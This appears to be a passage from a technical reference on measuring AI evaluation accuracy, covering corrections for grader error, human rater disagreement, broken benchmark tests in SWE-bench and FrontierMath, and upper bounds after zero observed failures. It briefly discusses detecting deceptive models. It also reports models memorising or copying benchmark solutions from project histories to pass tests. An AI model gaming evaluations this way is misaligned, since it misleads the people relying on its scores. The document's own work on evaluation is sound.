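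The reference standard is also weaker in AI evaluation. Passport records show whose face is in a photograph, and a machinist knows how deep a notch is. An AI evaluator can sometimes get close to that certainty for a mathematics problem or a piece of code. But experts may disagree about whether a reply gives dangerous help, or whether an agent should have looked up a laboratory result first. If they can't agree on criteria in advance, the evaluation falls into the FDA's last category, and the evaluator should report agreement with named raters instead of sensitivity.

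Chemists and inspectors can state a detection limit because they have units, such as micrograms or millimetres, that mean the same in every laboratory, but deceptiveness has no such unit. The frequency of a failure, such as "fails on 2% of items", is a reasonable substitute, but it depends on which items are tested, and a rare failure can be worse than a common one.

Finally, a laboratory can usually obtain as many independent test objects as its budget allows, such as 29 separate plates with cracks cut into them. An AI evaluator who wanted 29 deceptive models would probably train most of them from the same base model with similar methods, so an evaluation that caught one would be likely to catch the others. The 0.9<sup>29</sup> calculation assumes independent trials, so it would greatly overstate the evidence from 29 such detections. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent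 trials that would carry the same information, might be closer to two or three.

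## Correcting a pass rate for the grader's errors

An evaluator who knows how often a grader errs can estimate the pass rate that a perfect grader would have given. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. Researchers now apply it to LLM judges, language models that grade other models' answers.

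### The Rogan-Gladen formula

A grader flags the real failures that it catches and the sound items that it mistakes for failures. If *r* is the true failure rate, then

share flagged = *r* × sensitivity + (1 − *r*) × (1 − specificity).

The item-by-item calculation for the 97% pass rate left out the second term by assuming 100% specificity. Collecting the terms that contain *r* gives

share flagged = *r* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

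and therefore

*r* = (share flagged − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The numerator subtracts the false fails that the grader would produce if every item were sound. The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is the rate at which the grader flags real failures minus the rate at which it flags sound items. *J* is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags items at random. The formula is undefined when *J* is 0.

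With 3% of items flagged, the formula gives these true failure rates:

| Specificity | True failure rate, 60% sensitivity | True failure rate, 99% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| 99% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| 98% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 97% | 0% | 0% |

At 98% specificity, about 20 of the 30 flags in a 1,000-item suite are false fails, and at 97% all 30 are. At 96%, the formula gives a negative failure rate, which means the specificity estimate is too low or the grader happened to produce few false fails on this run. Evaluators normally report zero in that case.

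Specificity matters so much here because almost every item is a real pass that the grader could wrongly fail. For a grader with 60% sensitivity and 98% specificity, a one-point error in specificity changes the estimated failure rate by about 1.7 percentage points, while the same error in sensitivity changes it by 0.03. False passes still matter, since the grader passed 7 of the 17 real failures. But an evaluator who has measured only sensitivity can't tell whether a 97% pass rate reflects a failure rate of 5% or zero.

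### Which way the raw pass rate errs

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an uncorrected pass rate can be too high or too low. They treat a correct answer as the positive case, so their sensitivity is this report's specificity, and vice versa. In their main example, the grader rejects 70% of wrong answers and accepts 90% of correct ones.

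If a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a model that answers half the questions correctly gets a pass rate of 60%, and a model that answers 90% correctly gets 84%. The two kinds of error cancel at a true accuracy of 75%, which is the false pass rate divided by the sum of the two error rates, or 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1). The raw pass rate overstates accuracy below that point and understates it above. It also shrinks the gap between these two models from 40 points to 24.

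If a grader catches 60% of failures (its sensitivity) and passes 98% of the outputs that should pass (its specificity), its errors cancel when the true pass rate is 95.2%. Above that point the raw pass rate is too low, so a raw 97% corresponds to a true pass rate of 98.3%. If specificity were 99.9%, the errors would cancel at 99.75%, and the raw rate would be too high for nearly every system. Readers therefore need both error rates to know whether a raw pass rate is too high or too low.

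### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Evaluators have to estimate the two error rates on a calibration set, and this adds uncertainty to the usual sampling error. Let *f* be the share flagged among *n* test items, and let the calibration set contain *m*<sub>F</sub> failures and *m*<sub>S</sub> sound items. Writing Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the variance of the corrected failure rate is approximately

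[ *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *r*² Se(1 − Se)/*m*<sub>F</sub> + (1 − *r*)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*<sub>S</sub> ] / *J*².

The three terms in the bracket come from the test set, the labelled failures and the labelled sound items. Dividing by *J*² magnifies all of them when the grader is weak. Lee and colleagues use this formula to build a 95% interval, which they truncate at 0% and 100%. They also add a few imaginary passes and fails to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples.

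Suppose the evaluator measured the grader's 60% sensitivity on 100 failures and its 98% specificity on 100 sound items. The 97% pass rate on 1,000 test items then gives a 95% interval for the true failure rate of 0% to 6.3%. With 2,000 labelled sound items instead of 100, the interval is 0% to 4.2%. If the evaluator also enlarges the test set to 10,000 items, the interval narrows to 0.5% to 2.9% and excludes zero. An interval that ignored the grader's errors would run from about 2% to 4% on the original 1,000 items. It would be much narrower than the corrected interval, but wrongly centred on the uncorrected failure rate of 3%.

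In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration labels, Lee and colleagues found that their interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. The interval based on the raw pass rate almost never did, except near the point where the two kinds of error cancel.

#### How many labels, and of which kind

For the grader with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a very large test set, and a raw pass rate of 30%, Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 calibration labels give an interval narrower than 10 points. This seems optimistic, because their published formula gives a width of 13 points with 100 labels of each type, and getting below 10 takes about 180 of each type. A 30% pass rate is also an easy case. This grader would pass 30% of answers if every answer were wrong, so half of the interval falls below zero and is cut off. At a raw pass rate of 70%, the same formula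 requires about 560 labels in total.

The mix of labels matters as well as the number. Lee and colleagues show that when both error rates are small, the best ratio of labelled failures to labelled sound items is roughly

(share flagged / pass rate) × √(false pass rate / false fail rate).

For the 97% example, the ratio of failures to sound items is 0.03/0.97 × √(0.40/0.02), or 0.14, so 200 labels should cover about 24 failures and 176 sound items. They suggest labelling ten of each type first to get rough error rates, then using the formula to allocate the rest.

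Nobody knows which items are failures before labelling them. At a failure rate of 1.7%, finding 24 failures by labelling items at random would take about 1,400 labels. Labelling only the flagged items would be faster, but verification bias would inflate the measured sensitivity.

#### Results on real votes

On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Lee and colleagues treated the votes as the truth and had GPT-4.1-mini predict them for six older models. They repeated the analysis on 100 random splits of the votes, using 10% for calibration each time. The uncorrected win rates from GPT-4.1-mini's predictions were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

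The correction can also make a ranking worse. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, raw win rates put the six models in the right order in 86% of the splits, while corrected win rates did so in only 46%. The grader was already good at ranking, and the noise from calibrating on so few votes outweighed the reduction in bias. When the researchers used 40% of the votes for calibration, the corrected win rates gave the right order in 75% of the splits and the raw ones in 61%. With Gemini-3-Flash as the grader, the raw win rates never gave the right order, while the corrected ones did in 37% of the splits.

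### Combining the grader with human labels

An evaluator with human labels on a random sample could ignore the grader and report the failure rate in those labels. Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan-Gladen estimate is more precise than that rate, given the same number of labels and an unlimited test set. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for it to be more precise. Even at 90%, the estimate is more precise only when the model's true accuracy is between 17% and 83%.

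None of the seven graders tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences. Safety evaluations with pass rates near 97% fall well outside the favourable range unless the grader is nearly perfect.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, subtracts the humans' average from the grader's average on the human-labelled items, then subtracts that difference from the grader's result on the test set. Suppose a grader flags 3.0% of 10,000 test items, and humans label another 1,000 items drawn at random from the same run. On those 1,000, the grader flags 3.2% and the humans find failures in 1.8%. The grader's rate is 1.4 points too high on the labelled items, so the PPI estimate of the failure rate is 3.0% − 1.4% = 1.6%.

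A refinement called PPI++ starts from the humans' 1.8% and adjusts it by only a fraction of the difference between the grader's two results:

human rate + λ × (share flagged in test set − share flagged in calibration set).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. The evaluator chooses the λ that minimises the variance of the estimate. For a grader with 60% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the best λ in this example is about 0.3, and the estimate is 1.74%. A weaker grader gets a smaller λ, so the estimate moves towards the one from human labels alone instead of becoming unstable.

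Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that when the labelled items are a random part of the data, PPI++ has the smallest variance that any standard estimator can achieve in large samples. Ordinary PPI comes next, and Rogan-Gladen is always the least precise of the three unless the grader is perfect. Their variance formulas give these standard errors for the 97% example, with 1,000 random human labels, an unlimited test set and 98% specificity:

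| Method | Standard error, 60% sensitivity (true failure rate 1.7%) | Standard error, 99% sensitivity (true failure rate 1.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.37 points | 0.26 points |
| Human labels alone | 0.41 points | 0.32 points |
| PPI | 0.51 points | 0.44 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.83 points | 0.46 points |

Even the grader with 99% sensitivity adds little to the human labels, because about two thirds of its flags are false. So when failures are rare, a cheap automatic grader doesn't remove the need for a large human-labelled sample.

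PPI++ also gave narrower intervals than Rogan-Gladen on real data. Chen and colleagues estimated how often users preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. Each estimate used 414 to 494 comparisons, 10% of which had human labels. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, out of a possible 100.

### When the calibration data differ from the test data

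Rogan-Gladen is useful because evaluators often can't label a random sample of the test data. They may have labelled a calibration set months earlier, or deliberately filled it with failures to measure sensitivity. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) separates the methods by whether they model the grader's error rates, as Rogan-Gladen does, or treat its verdicts only as a signal, as PPI does. This difference determines what must stay the same between the calibration and test data for each method to work.

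PPI requires the average difference between grader and human labels to be the same in the calibration and test sets, but that difference depends on how common failures are. Suppose half of the calibration items are failures. A grader with 60% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 31% of them, which is 19 points too low. If it then flags 3% of the test items, PPI adds the 19 points and estimates a failure rate of 22%. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct rate, 1.7%, because it requires only that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where true accuracy was 50% in the test set and ranged from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. PPI was biased whenever the two accuracies differed, while Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased throughout.

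But sensitivity and specificity often change too. In the earlier example of the spectrum effect, the grader caught 84% of the failures in a calibration set of mostly blatant ones, but only 51% of a newer model's subtler failures. If the newer model fails on 5% of items and the grader raises no false alarms, it flags 2.55% of items. Dividing by the old 84% gives a corrected failure rate of 3.0%, so the newer model looks much safer than it is.

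#### One calibration set for two models

Developers are especially tempted to reuse a calibration set when they already have labels for an old model and want to compare a new one with it. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested such reuse on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions whose answer key gives each model's true accuracy. The graders read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer.

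Gemma 3 12B's actual accuracy on biology questions was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. But its raw pass rate was 12.7 points lower, because the grader, Mistral Large, wrongly rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct answers and only 1% of Qwen's. When Fiedler corrected both pass rates using the grader's error rates on Qwen's labeled answers, Gemma appeared 33 points worse, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The formula applied Qwen's 1% rejection rate to Gemma's correct answers, so it counted Gemma's other rejected answers as wrong.

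In this reference's terms, if model A borrows model B's error rates, the bias in A's failure rate in large samples is

[ *r*<sub>A</sub> × (Se<sub>A</sub> − Se<sub>B</sub>) − (1 − *r*<sub>A</sub>) × (Sp<sub>A</sub> − Sp<sub>B</sub>) ] / *J*<sub>B</sub>.

For Gemma this comes to about 46 points, which accounts for most of the 52-point error in its corrected accuracy. When failures are rare, the second term dominates, so even a small difference in specificity matters. With *J* = 0.58 and a failure rate of 1.7%, a grader whose specificity is one point lower on the new model would make that model's failure rate look twice as high as it is.

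Labeling answers from both models did not reliably fix this. With separate calibration sets, Rogan-Gladen gave a difference in biology of −0.2 points, with an interval from −64 to +53. The interval was so wide because the grader's *J* for Gemma was only 0.09, so the formula multiplied every sampling error by about 11. The PPI++ estimate had Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, and its interval excluded the true 4.8 even with labels for a third of the questions. Using PPI++ with the same calibration set for both models wouldn't help either, because Fiedler shows that removing the bias requires a λ of 1/*J*, which turns PPI++ into Rogan-Gladen.

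A weak grader can also make the accuracy estimate for a single model unreliable. On law questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 33%, but Mistral Large, whose *J* was 0.14, passed 72% of its answers. Even with about 370 questions available for calibration, Rogan-Gladen estimated an accuracy of 2%, with an interval from 0% to 38%. PPI++ estimated 37% from the same labels because it relied mostly on the answer key, which was used here in place of human labels.

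Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, the difference between the two values, and the confidence interval for that difference. A clear difference is a good reason not to share a calibration set, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that sharing is safe. On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied and the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, yet Rogan-Gladen with shared labels put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. The calibration set was too small to detect a difference in *J* that was large enough to distort the comparison.

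The safest design is therefore to label a random sample of each model's test run and use PPI++. Rogan-Gladen is more useful when the labels have to come from elsewhere, provided the evaluator has evidence that the grader makes the same errors on the new system.

### When people disagree about the labels

These corrections all treat the human label as the truth, but people make mistakes and often disagree about whether an answer is harmful or helpful. The corrections can therefore only estimate the pass rate that the human labellers would have given, including their mistakes.

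Those mistakes distort the estimate more when failures are rare. Suppose 1.7% of 10,000 calibration items are real failures, and the labellers recognise all of them but also mark 1% of the sound items as failures. They record about 270 failures, of which 98 are mistakes. A grader with 60% sensitivity catches 103 of the real failures and flags 2 of the mislabelled items, so its measured sensitivity is 105/270, or 39%. The Rogan-Gladen formula then gives a failure rate of 2.7%, the same as the labellers' figure.

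How much people disagree depends on the task. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) lists public datasets in which Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, ranges from 0.09 to 0.94. Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

When human raters rarely agree, their labels may be too unreliable to calibrate a grader. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, found a kappa of only 0.17 between a non-expert and a professional annotation team who labelled the same 90 items. Two frontier models from different developers had a kappa of 0.60. The models may have been better at the task, but shared training data or habits could also produce that agreement. The study concludes that its next version needs fewer categories, criteria that raters can check, and a measurement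 of human agreement before anyone scores a grader against the labels. That order is sensible, although two human raters are too few to show how much experts would disagree.

#### How many raters per item

Another response to disagreement is to ask more people. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a fixed budget of ratings between more items and more raters per item. They built a simulator that imitates the ratings in five datasets, most of them about subjective judgements such as whether a comment is toxic or a chatbot's reply is safe. With it, they simulated one model that answers as the human raters do and another with added noise, then checked which budgets made it possible to tell the two apart reliably. They tried totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings and up to 500 raters per item.

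The smallest sufficient set of ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item. For every dataset, it contained at most 1,000 ratings under at least one measure of performance. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. They add that the best split between items and raters depends on the aim. Evaluators who want to know whether a model matches the majority vote should generally use more items, while those who want to capture the range of opinion need more raters per item.

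A handful of raters can be too few. If 60% of people would call a reply unsafe, a panel of three will call it safe by majority vote 35% of the time, and a panel of eleven will do so 25% of the time. If 90% would call it unsafe, a panel of three will call it safe only 3% of the time. An evaluator could therefore start with three raters on every item and add more only where they disagree.

The threshold of ten doesn't transfer directly to calibration sets, because the simulations compared two models instead of estimating a grader's error rates, and they drew each item's ratings independently. Real raters have habits, such as being strict on every item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for this by following each simulated rater across items. On one measure, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 for a dataset on chatbot safety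 and from 9 to 20 for the toxicity dataset. For rare and clear-cut failures, extra items probably help more than extra raters, because the main difficulty is finding enough failures.

Evaluators can also score each item by the share of raters who would call it a failure. If 4 in 10 raters would call a reply unsafe, it counts as 0.4 of a failure, and the failure rate is the average of these shares. One randomly chosen rater per item is enough to estimate this average without bias. PPI works with such shares directly, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula requires a yes or no for every item. The result depends on who the raters are, so two evaluators can report different failure rates for the same answers without either making a mistake.

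## Wrong answer keys and faulty unit tests

People write answer keys and unit tests, and both can reject correct work or accept wrong work. Because a key or a set of tests usually gives the same verdict every time, evaluators tend to treat it as the truth and don't measure its errors. Recent audits of well-known coding and mathematics benchmarks found high error rates, though the rates depend heavily on which items the auditors chose to examine.

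### Correct code that fails the tests

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems. The model sees the bug report but not the tests, which came with the human developers' fix. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and removed those that seemed unfair.

Many unfair problems survived that review, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the description:

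- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, because they required details that the description left open. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a fix that does the same job under another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, because they checked for extra functionality. One description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three, so models that correctly repaired the bug described still failed.
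- The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

### What a perfect solver would score

Since 59.4% of 138 is 82, at least 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. If their tests rejected every correct solution and the other 418 problems were sound, a perfect solver would score 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so there was little room left for real improvement.

A model that scored above 83.6% would have passed some tests that it could not have satisfied from the description alone. It might have remembered the human fix, because the problems come from public code that developers also train models on. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce fixes or descriptions for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the auditors had considered almost impossible. One needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't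 explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it associated the parameter with a particular release of the software.

Evaluators can stop a model from looking up the fix during the test. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* documentation, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks itself, blocks network access and deletes the part of the project's history that contains the fix. Neither measure removes what the model learned in training.

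A model can also score above the ceiling without memorisation, because a faulty test may accept some correct solutions, for example when the model happens to use the expected function name. So a score above the ceiling is a reason to check which of the faulty problems the model passed, and how. A model that scores below the ceiling may still have memorised some solutions. If GPT-5.2's 31 surprising solutions were all to problems among the 82 faulty ones, they added 6.2 points to its score.

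The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the 362 problems that OpenAI left out of the audit. A test that rejects correct code makes models fail, so problems that o3 often failed are much more likely than the others to have such a test. Applying the rate to the whole benchmark would give 297 faulty problems and a maximum score of 41%, about half of what the best models scored. The audit supports only a lower limit of 16% for the share of the benchmark that is faulty.

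### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks by examining the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. Researchers assisted by AI agents then judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

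The ceiling is higher than the 70% these figures suggest, because some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, which lets incomplete solutions pass but doesn't fail correct ones. Such tests were the main fault in about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark) according to the agent-assisted review, and about 69 (9.4%) according to the engineers. That leaves about 170 or 180 tasks that could fail correct work, and a ceiling of 77% or 75%, respectively. The two reviews therefore nearly agree on how many tasks could fail correct work, although their totals for broken tasks differ by 49.

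The best score, 80.3%, is above both ceilings, and copying may be part of the reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so the 30% excludes faults the filter missed, and we can't tell how often the same reviewers would call an unflagged task broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes one person's audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests. That range is close to the 23% to 25% that OpenAI's two reviews imply for false fails, though one auditor's judgement is weaker evidence.

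### Errors in a mathematics benchmark

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, which expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and it gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

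The final count after human review was higher. In its 12 June 2026 version, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, leaving 338. Epoch therefore found errors in 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. Unlike OpenAI's 59.4%, this rate is for the whole benchmark, because Epoch didn't limit its review to problems that models had failed.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose on the corrected version, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 87% on Tiers 1–3, the easier part. In the old version, 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers had errors. If every error had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect solver would have scored 57%.

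#### What to do with old scores

No formula converts an old score into a new one, because the new score depends on which problems the model solved. Suppose a model solved 150 of the 300 old problems in Tiers 1–3, all of them among the 172 without errors. On the new version, it keeps those 150 and might solve any number of the 123 corrected problems, so its new score could be between 51% and 93%.

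If a correction changes only the answer key, evaluators can regrade the answers they saved. If it changes the problem's wording, they have to rerun the model, which may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn it. Epoch kept the old version of FrontierMath on a separate page and calculated new scores for some notable models, according to a repost of its announcement in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Plotting old and new scores on the same line can make the correction look like progress.

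Evaluators can also publish a second score that leaves out the faulty items, as *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes for coding benchmarks. This needs no new runs. If a model passed 400 problems on SWE-bench Verified, including 20 of the 82 faulty ones, its second score would be 380 out of 418, or 91% instead of 80%. But the auditors found those 82 by examining problems that a model often failed, so removing them will raise most models' scores. The second score also still counts any wrong solutions that passed the tests for the remaining problems.

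### Wrong code that passes the tests

Weak tests are an old problem in code benchmarks. In 2023, EvalPlus expanded the tests of two earlier benchmarks because the original tests accepted incorrect programs. More recent studies have re-examined patches (proposed code changes) that passed SWE-bench Verified.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 passing patches from three AI tools. SWE-bench runs only the test files that human developers edited in their own fix. When the researchers ran each project's full set of tests, they found that 7.8% of the patches were wrong.

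They also had a language model write tests to reveal differences between each patch and the human fix, and 29.6% of the patches differed. A different patch can still be correct, so they inspected 77 of these by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. From this they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, counting every undecided patch as right. If every undecided patch were wrong, the figure would be about 31%.

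*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) built stronger tests for the same benchmark. A language model wrote subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark, scores fell by 16 points on average, so its tests were no better.

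The 19.8% is the share of passing patches that are wrong, which depends on how many correct patches the agents wrote. It is not the tests' false pass rate, which is the share of wrong patches that pass and can't be calculated without the patches that failed. The original tests rejected 21.2% of the top agent's patches, and the stronger tests rejected 37.8%. If the stronger tests are always right, the original ones had a sensitivity of 21.2/37.8, or 56%, close to the 60% used as an illustration in the LessWrong post on alignment evaluations. But an earlier set of additional tests, UTBoost, lowered the same agent's score only to 77.8%, a rejection rate of 22.2%. With UTBoost as the reference standard, the original tests' sensitivity would be 95%.

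Stronger tests also have faults. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 problems by hand and found that for 53 of them, their new tests required details specific to the human fix. They repaired those tests before calculating the 19.8%. Excluding the 53 problems would reduce the number of rejected patches to 1,683.

Some rejections are also debatable. In one problem, 25 patches failed a new test because they didn't handle a password stored as a number. Yu and colleagues count this as a bug, since the human fix converts the password to text. But if the bug report never mentioned such passwords, OpenAI's auditors might have called the new test too wide.

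#### Checks on security patches

A very simple test can miss most failures. Many benchmarks for AI security patching check only whether the input that used to crash the program still does. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that researchers at Northwestern University gave AI agents 112 real security bugs to fix. The newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash in about 90% of cases but passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers in only about 61%.

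If the maintainers' tests are right, and every patch that leaves the crash in place also fails them, then 39% of the patches were failures and the crash check caught 10 of those 39 percentage points, a sensitivity of about 26%. But the maintainers' tests were not always right. In one case, the benchmark scored a correct fix as a failure because the agent had also added its own test, which clashed with the maintainers' test file.

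#### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, used human judgement as the reference standard in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 problems, along with 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers were not told which patches were by AI, and they approved only 68% of the human patches.

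METR divided each model's approval rate by 68% to allow for this strictness. This is the correction formula with a 32% false fail rate and no false passes, and it assumes that all the human patches were good. After the adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their automated test scores.

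Maintainers rejected some of these patches because they didn't fix the bug or broke something else, but rejected others only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Whether the style and convention rejections count as false passes depends on what the score is supposed to predict. A company that wants to know how much work an agent will save should count them. METR also points out that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review.

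### Choosing which items to audit

Auditing only failed items can raise the score but not lower it, because the only errors to find are false fails. Wang and Yu and their colleagues examined only patches that had passed, so their corrections can only lower the score. To estimate the true score, an evaluator needs to audit random samples of both passed and failed items.

Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 problems, and experts review 50 randomly chosen passes and 50 randomly chosen failures. They find 10 wrong verdicts in each sample. This implies about 80 false passes among the 400 passes and 20 false fails among the 100 failures, so the model solved about 400 − 80 + 20 = 340 problems, or 68%. Reviewing only the failures would have given an estimate of 84%, and reviewing only the passes 64%.

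Nobody has published such an audit for the top agent in Yu and colleagues' study, but the separate audits give a rough range. The stronger tests leave it with 311 correct patches out of 500. If it also wrote correct patches for all 82 problems that OpenAI found faulty, and the tests wrongly rejected every one, the total would be 393. Its true score would be between 62% and 79% if the stronger tests are right and OpenAI found all the false fails. The published 78.8% is at the top of that range.

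METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid patches for only one problem, or 3.7%. This is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but METR's sample was small and not chosen at random. Even for a random sample of 27, the 95% interval would extend to 19%. The audits also measured different things. OpenAI's engineers checked whether a problem's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers checked whether the tests had rejected a particular valid patch. When a model writes a bad patch for a problem with faulty tests, only OpenAI's method counts a fault. To correct a particular model's score, evaluators need METR's kind of count, from a much larger, random sample of that model's failures.

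## What a run with no observed failures shows

A model can pass every prompt in a safety evaluation and still have a failure rate above zero. For example, a model that gives a harmful reply to 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of getting through 520 prompts without giving one. A run with no flagged failures does set an upper limit on the failure rate, but the limit depends on how many independent trials the run contained, how well the grader detects failures, and whether every check actually ran.

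### The rule of three

Let *p* be the failure rate, and assume for now that the trials are independent and the grader never misses a failure. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate that makes this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

If a run of 520 trials has no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. At any higher rate, more than 95% of such runs would contain at least one failure. Aircraft inspectors use the same equation when they require 29 hits out of 29.

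When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> is close to e<sup>−*np*</sup>, so the limit is close to −ln(0.05)/*n* = 2.996/*n*, or roughly 3/*n*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. In 1995, when endoscopic surgery was booming and some surgeons were claiming zero mortality, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded doctors of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They recommend it for more than 30 patients. For ten patients, it gives a limit of 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%.

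The exact formula is the zero-failure case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, a confidence interval calculated directly from the binomial distribution. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, point out that the rule of three comes from the one-sided version of this interval. Many programs print the two-sided version, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end and raises the limit for 520 trials to 0.71%. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the two-sided version to language models with 99% confidence, which would raise that limit to 1.0%. Reports therefore need to state a limit's confidence level and whether it is one-sided or two-sided.

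The margin of error that most people learn first, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, doesn't work here because it is calculated from the observed failure rate, so its width is zero when there are no failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found zero-width intervals in results from a 20-question test of tool use. The exact upper limit after 20 questions with no failures is 14%. Bowyer et al. prefer two alternatives to the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is often wider than necessary, but the choice hardly matters with zero failures. One of the two, the Wilson interval, has an upper limit of 0.73% for 520 trials.

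The limit on the failure rate applies only to the conditions tested. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's replies to a single prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. They saw no harmful replies at 0.7 and four at 1.0. The result at 0.7 sets a valid limit for that prompt at that temperature, but it gives no assurance at higher temperatures.

#### A limit is not an estimate

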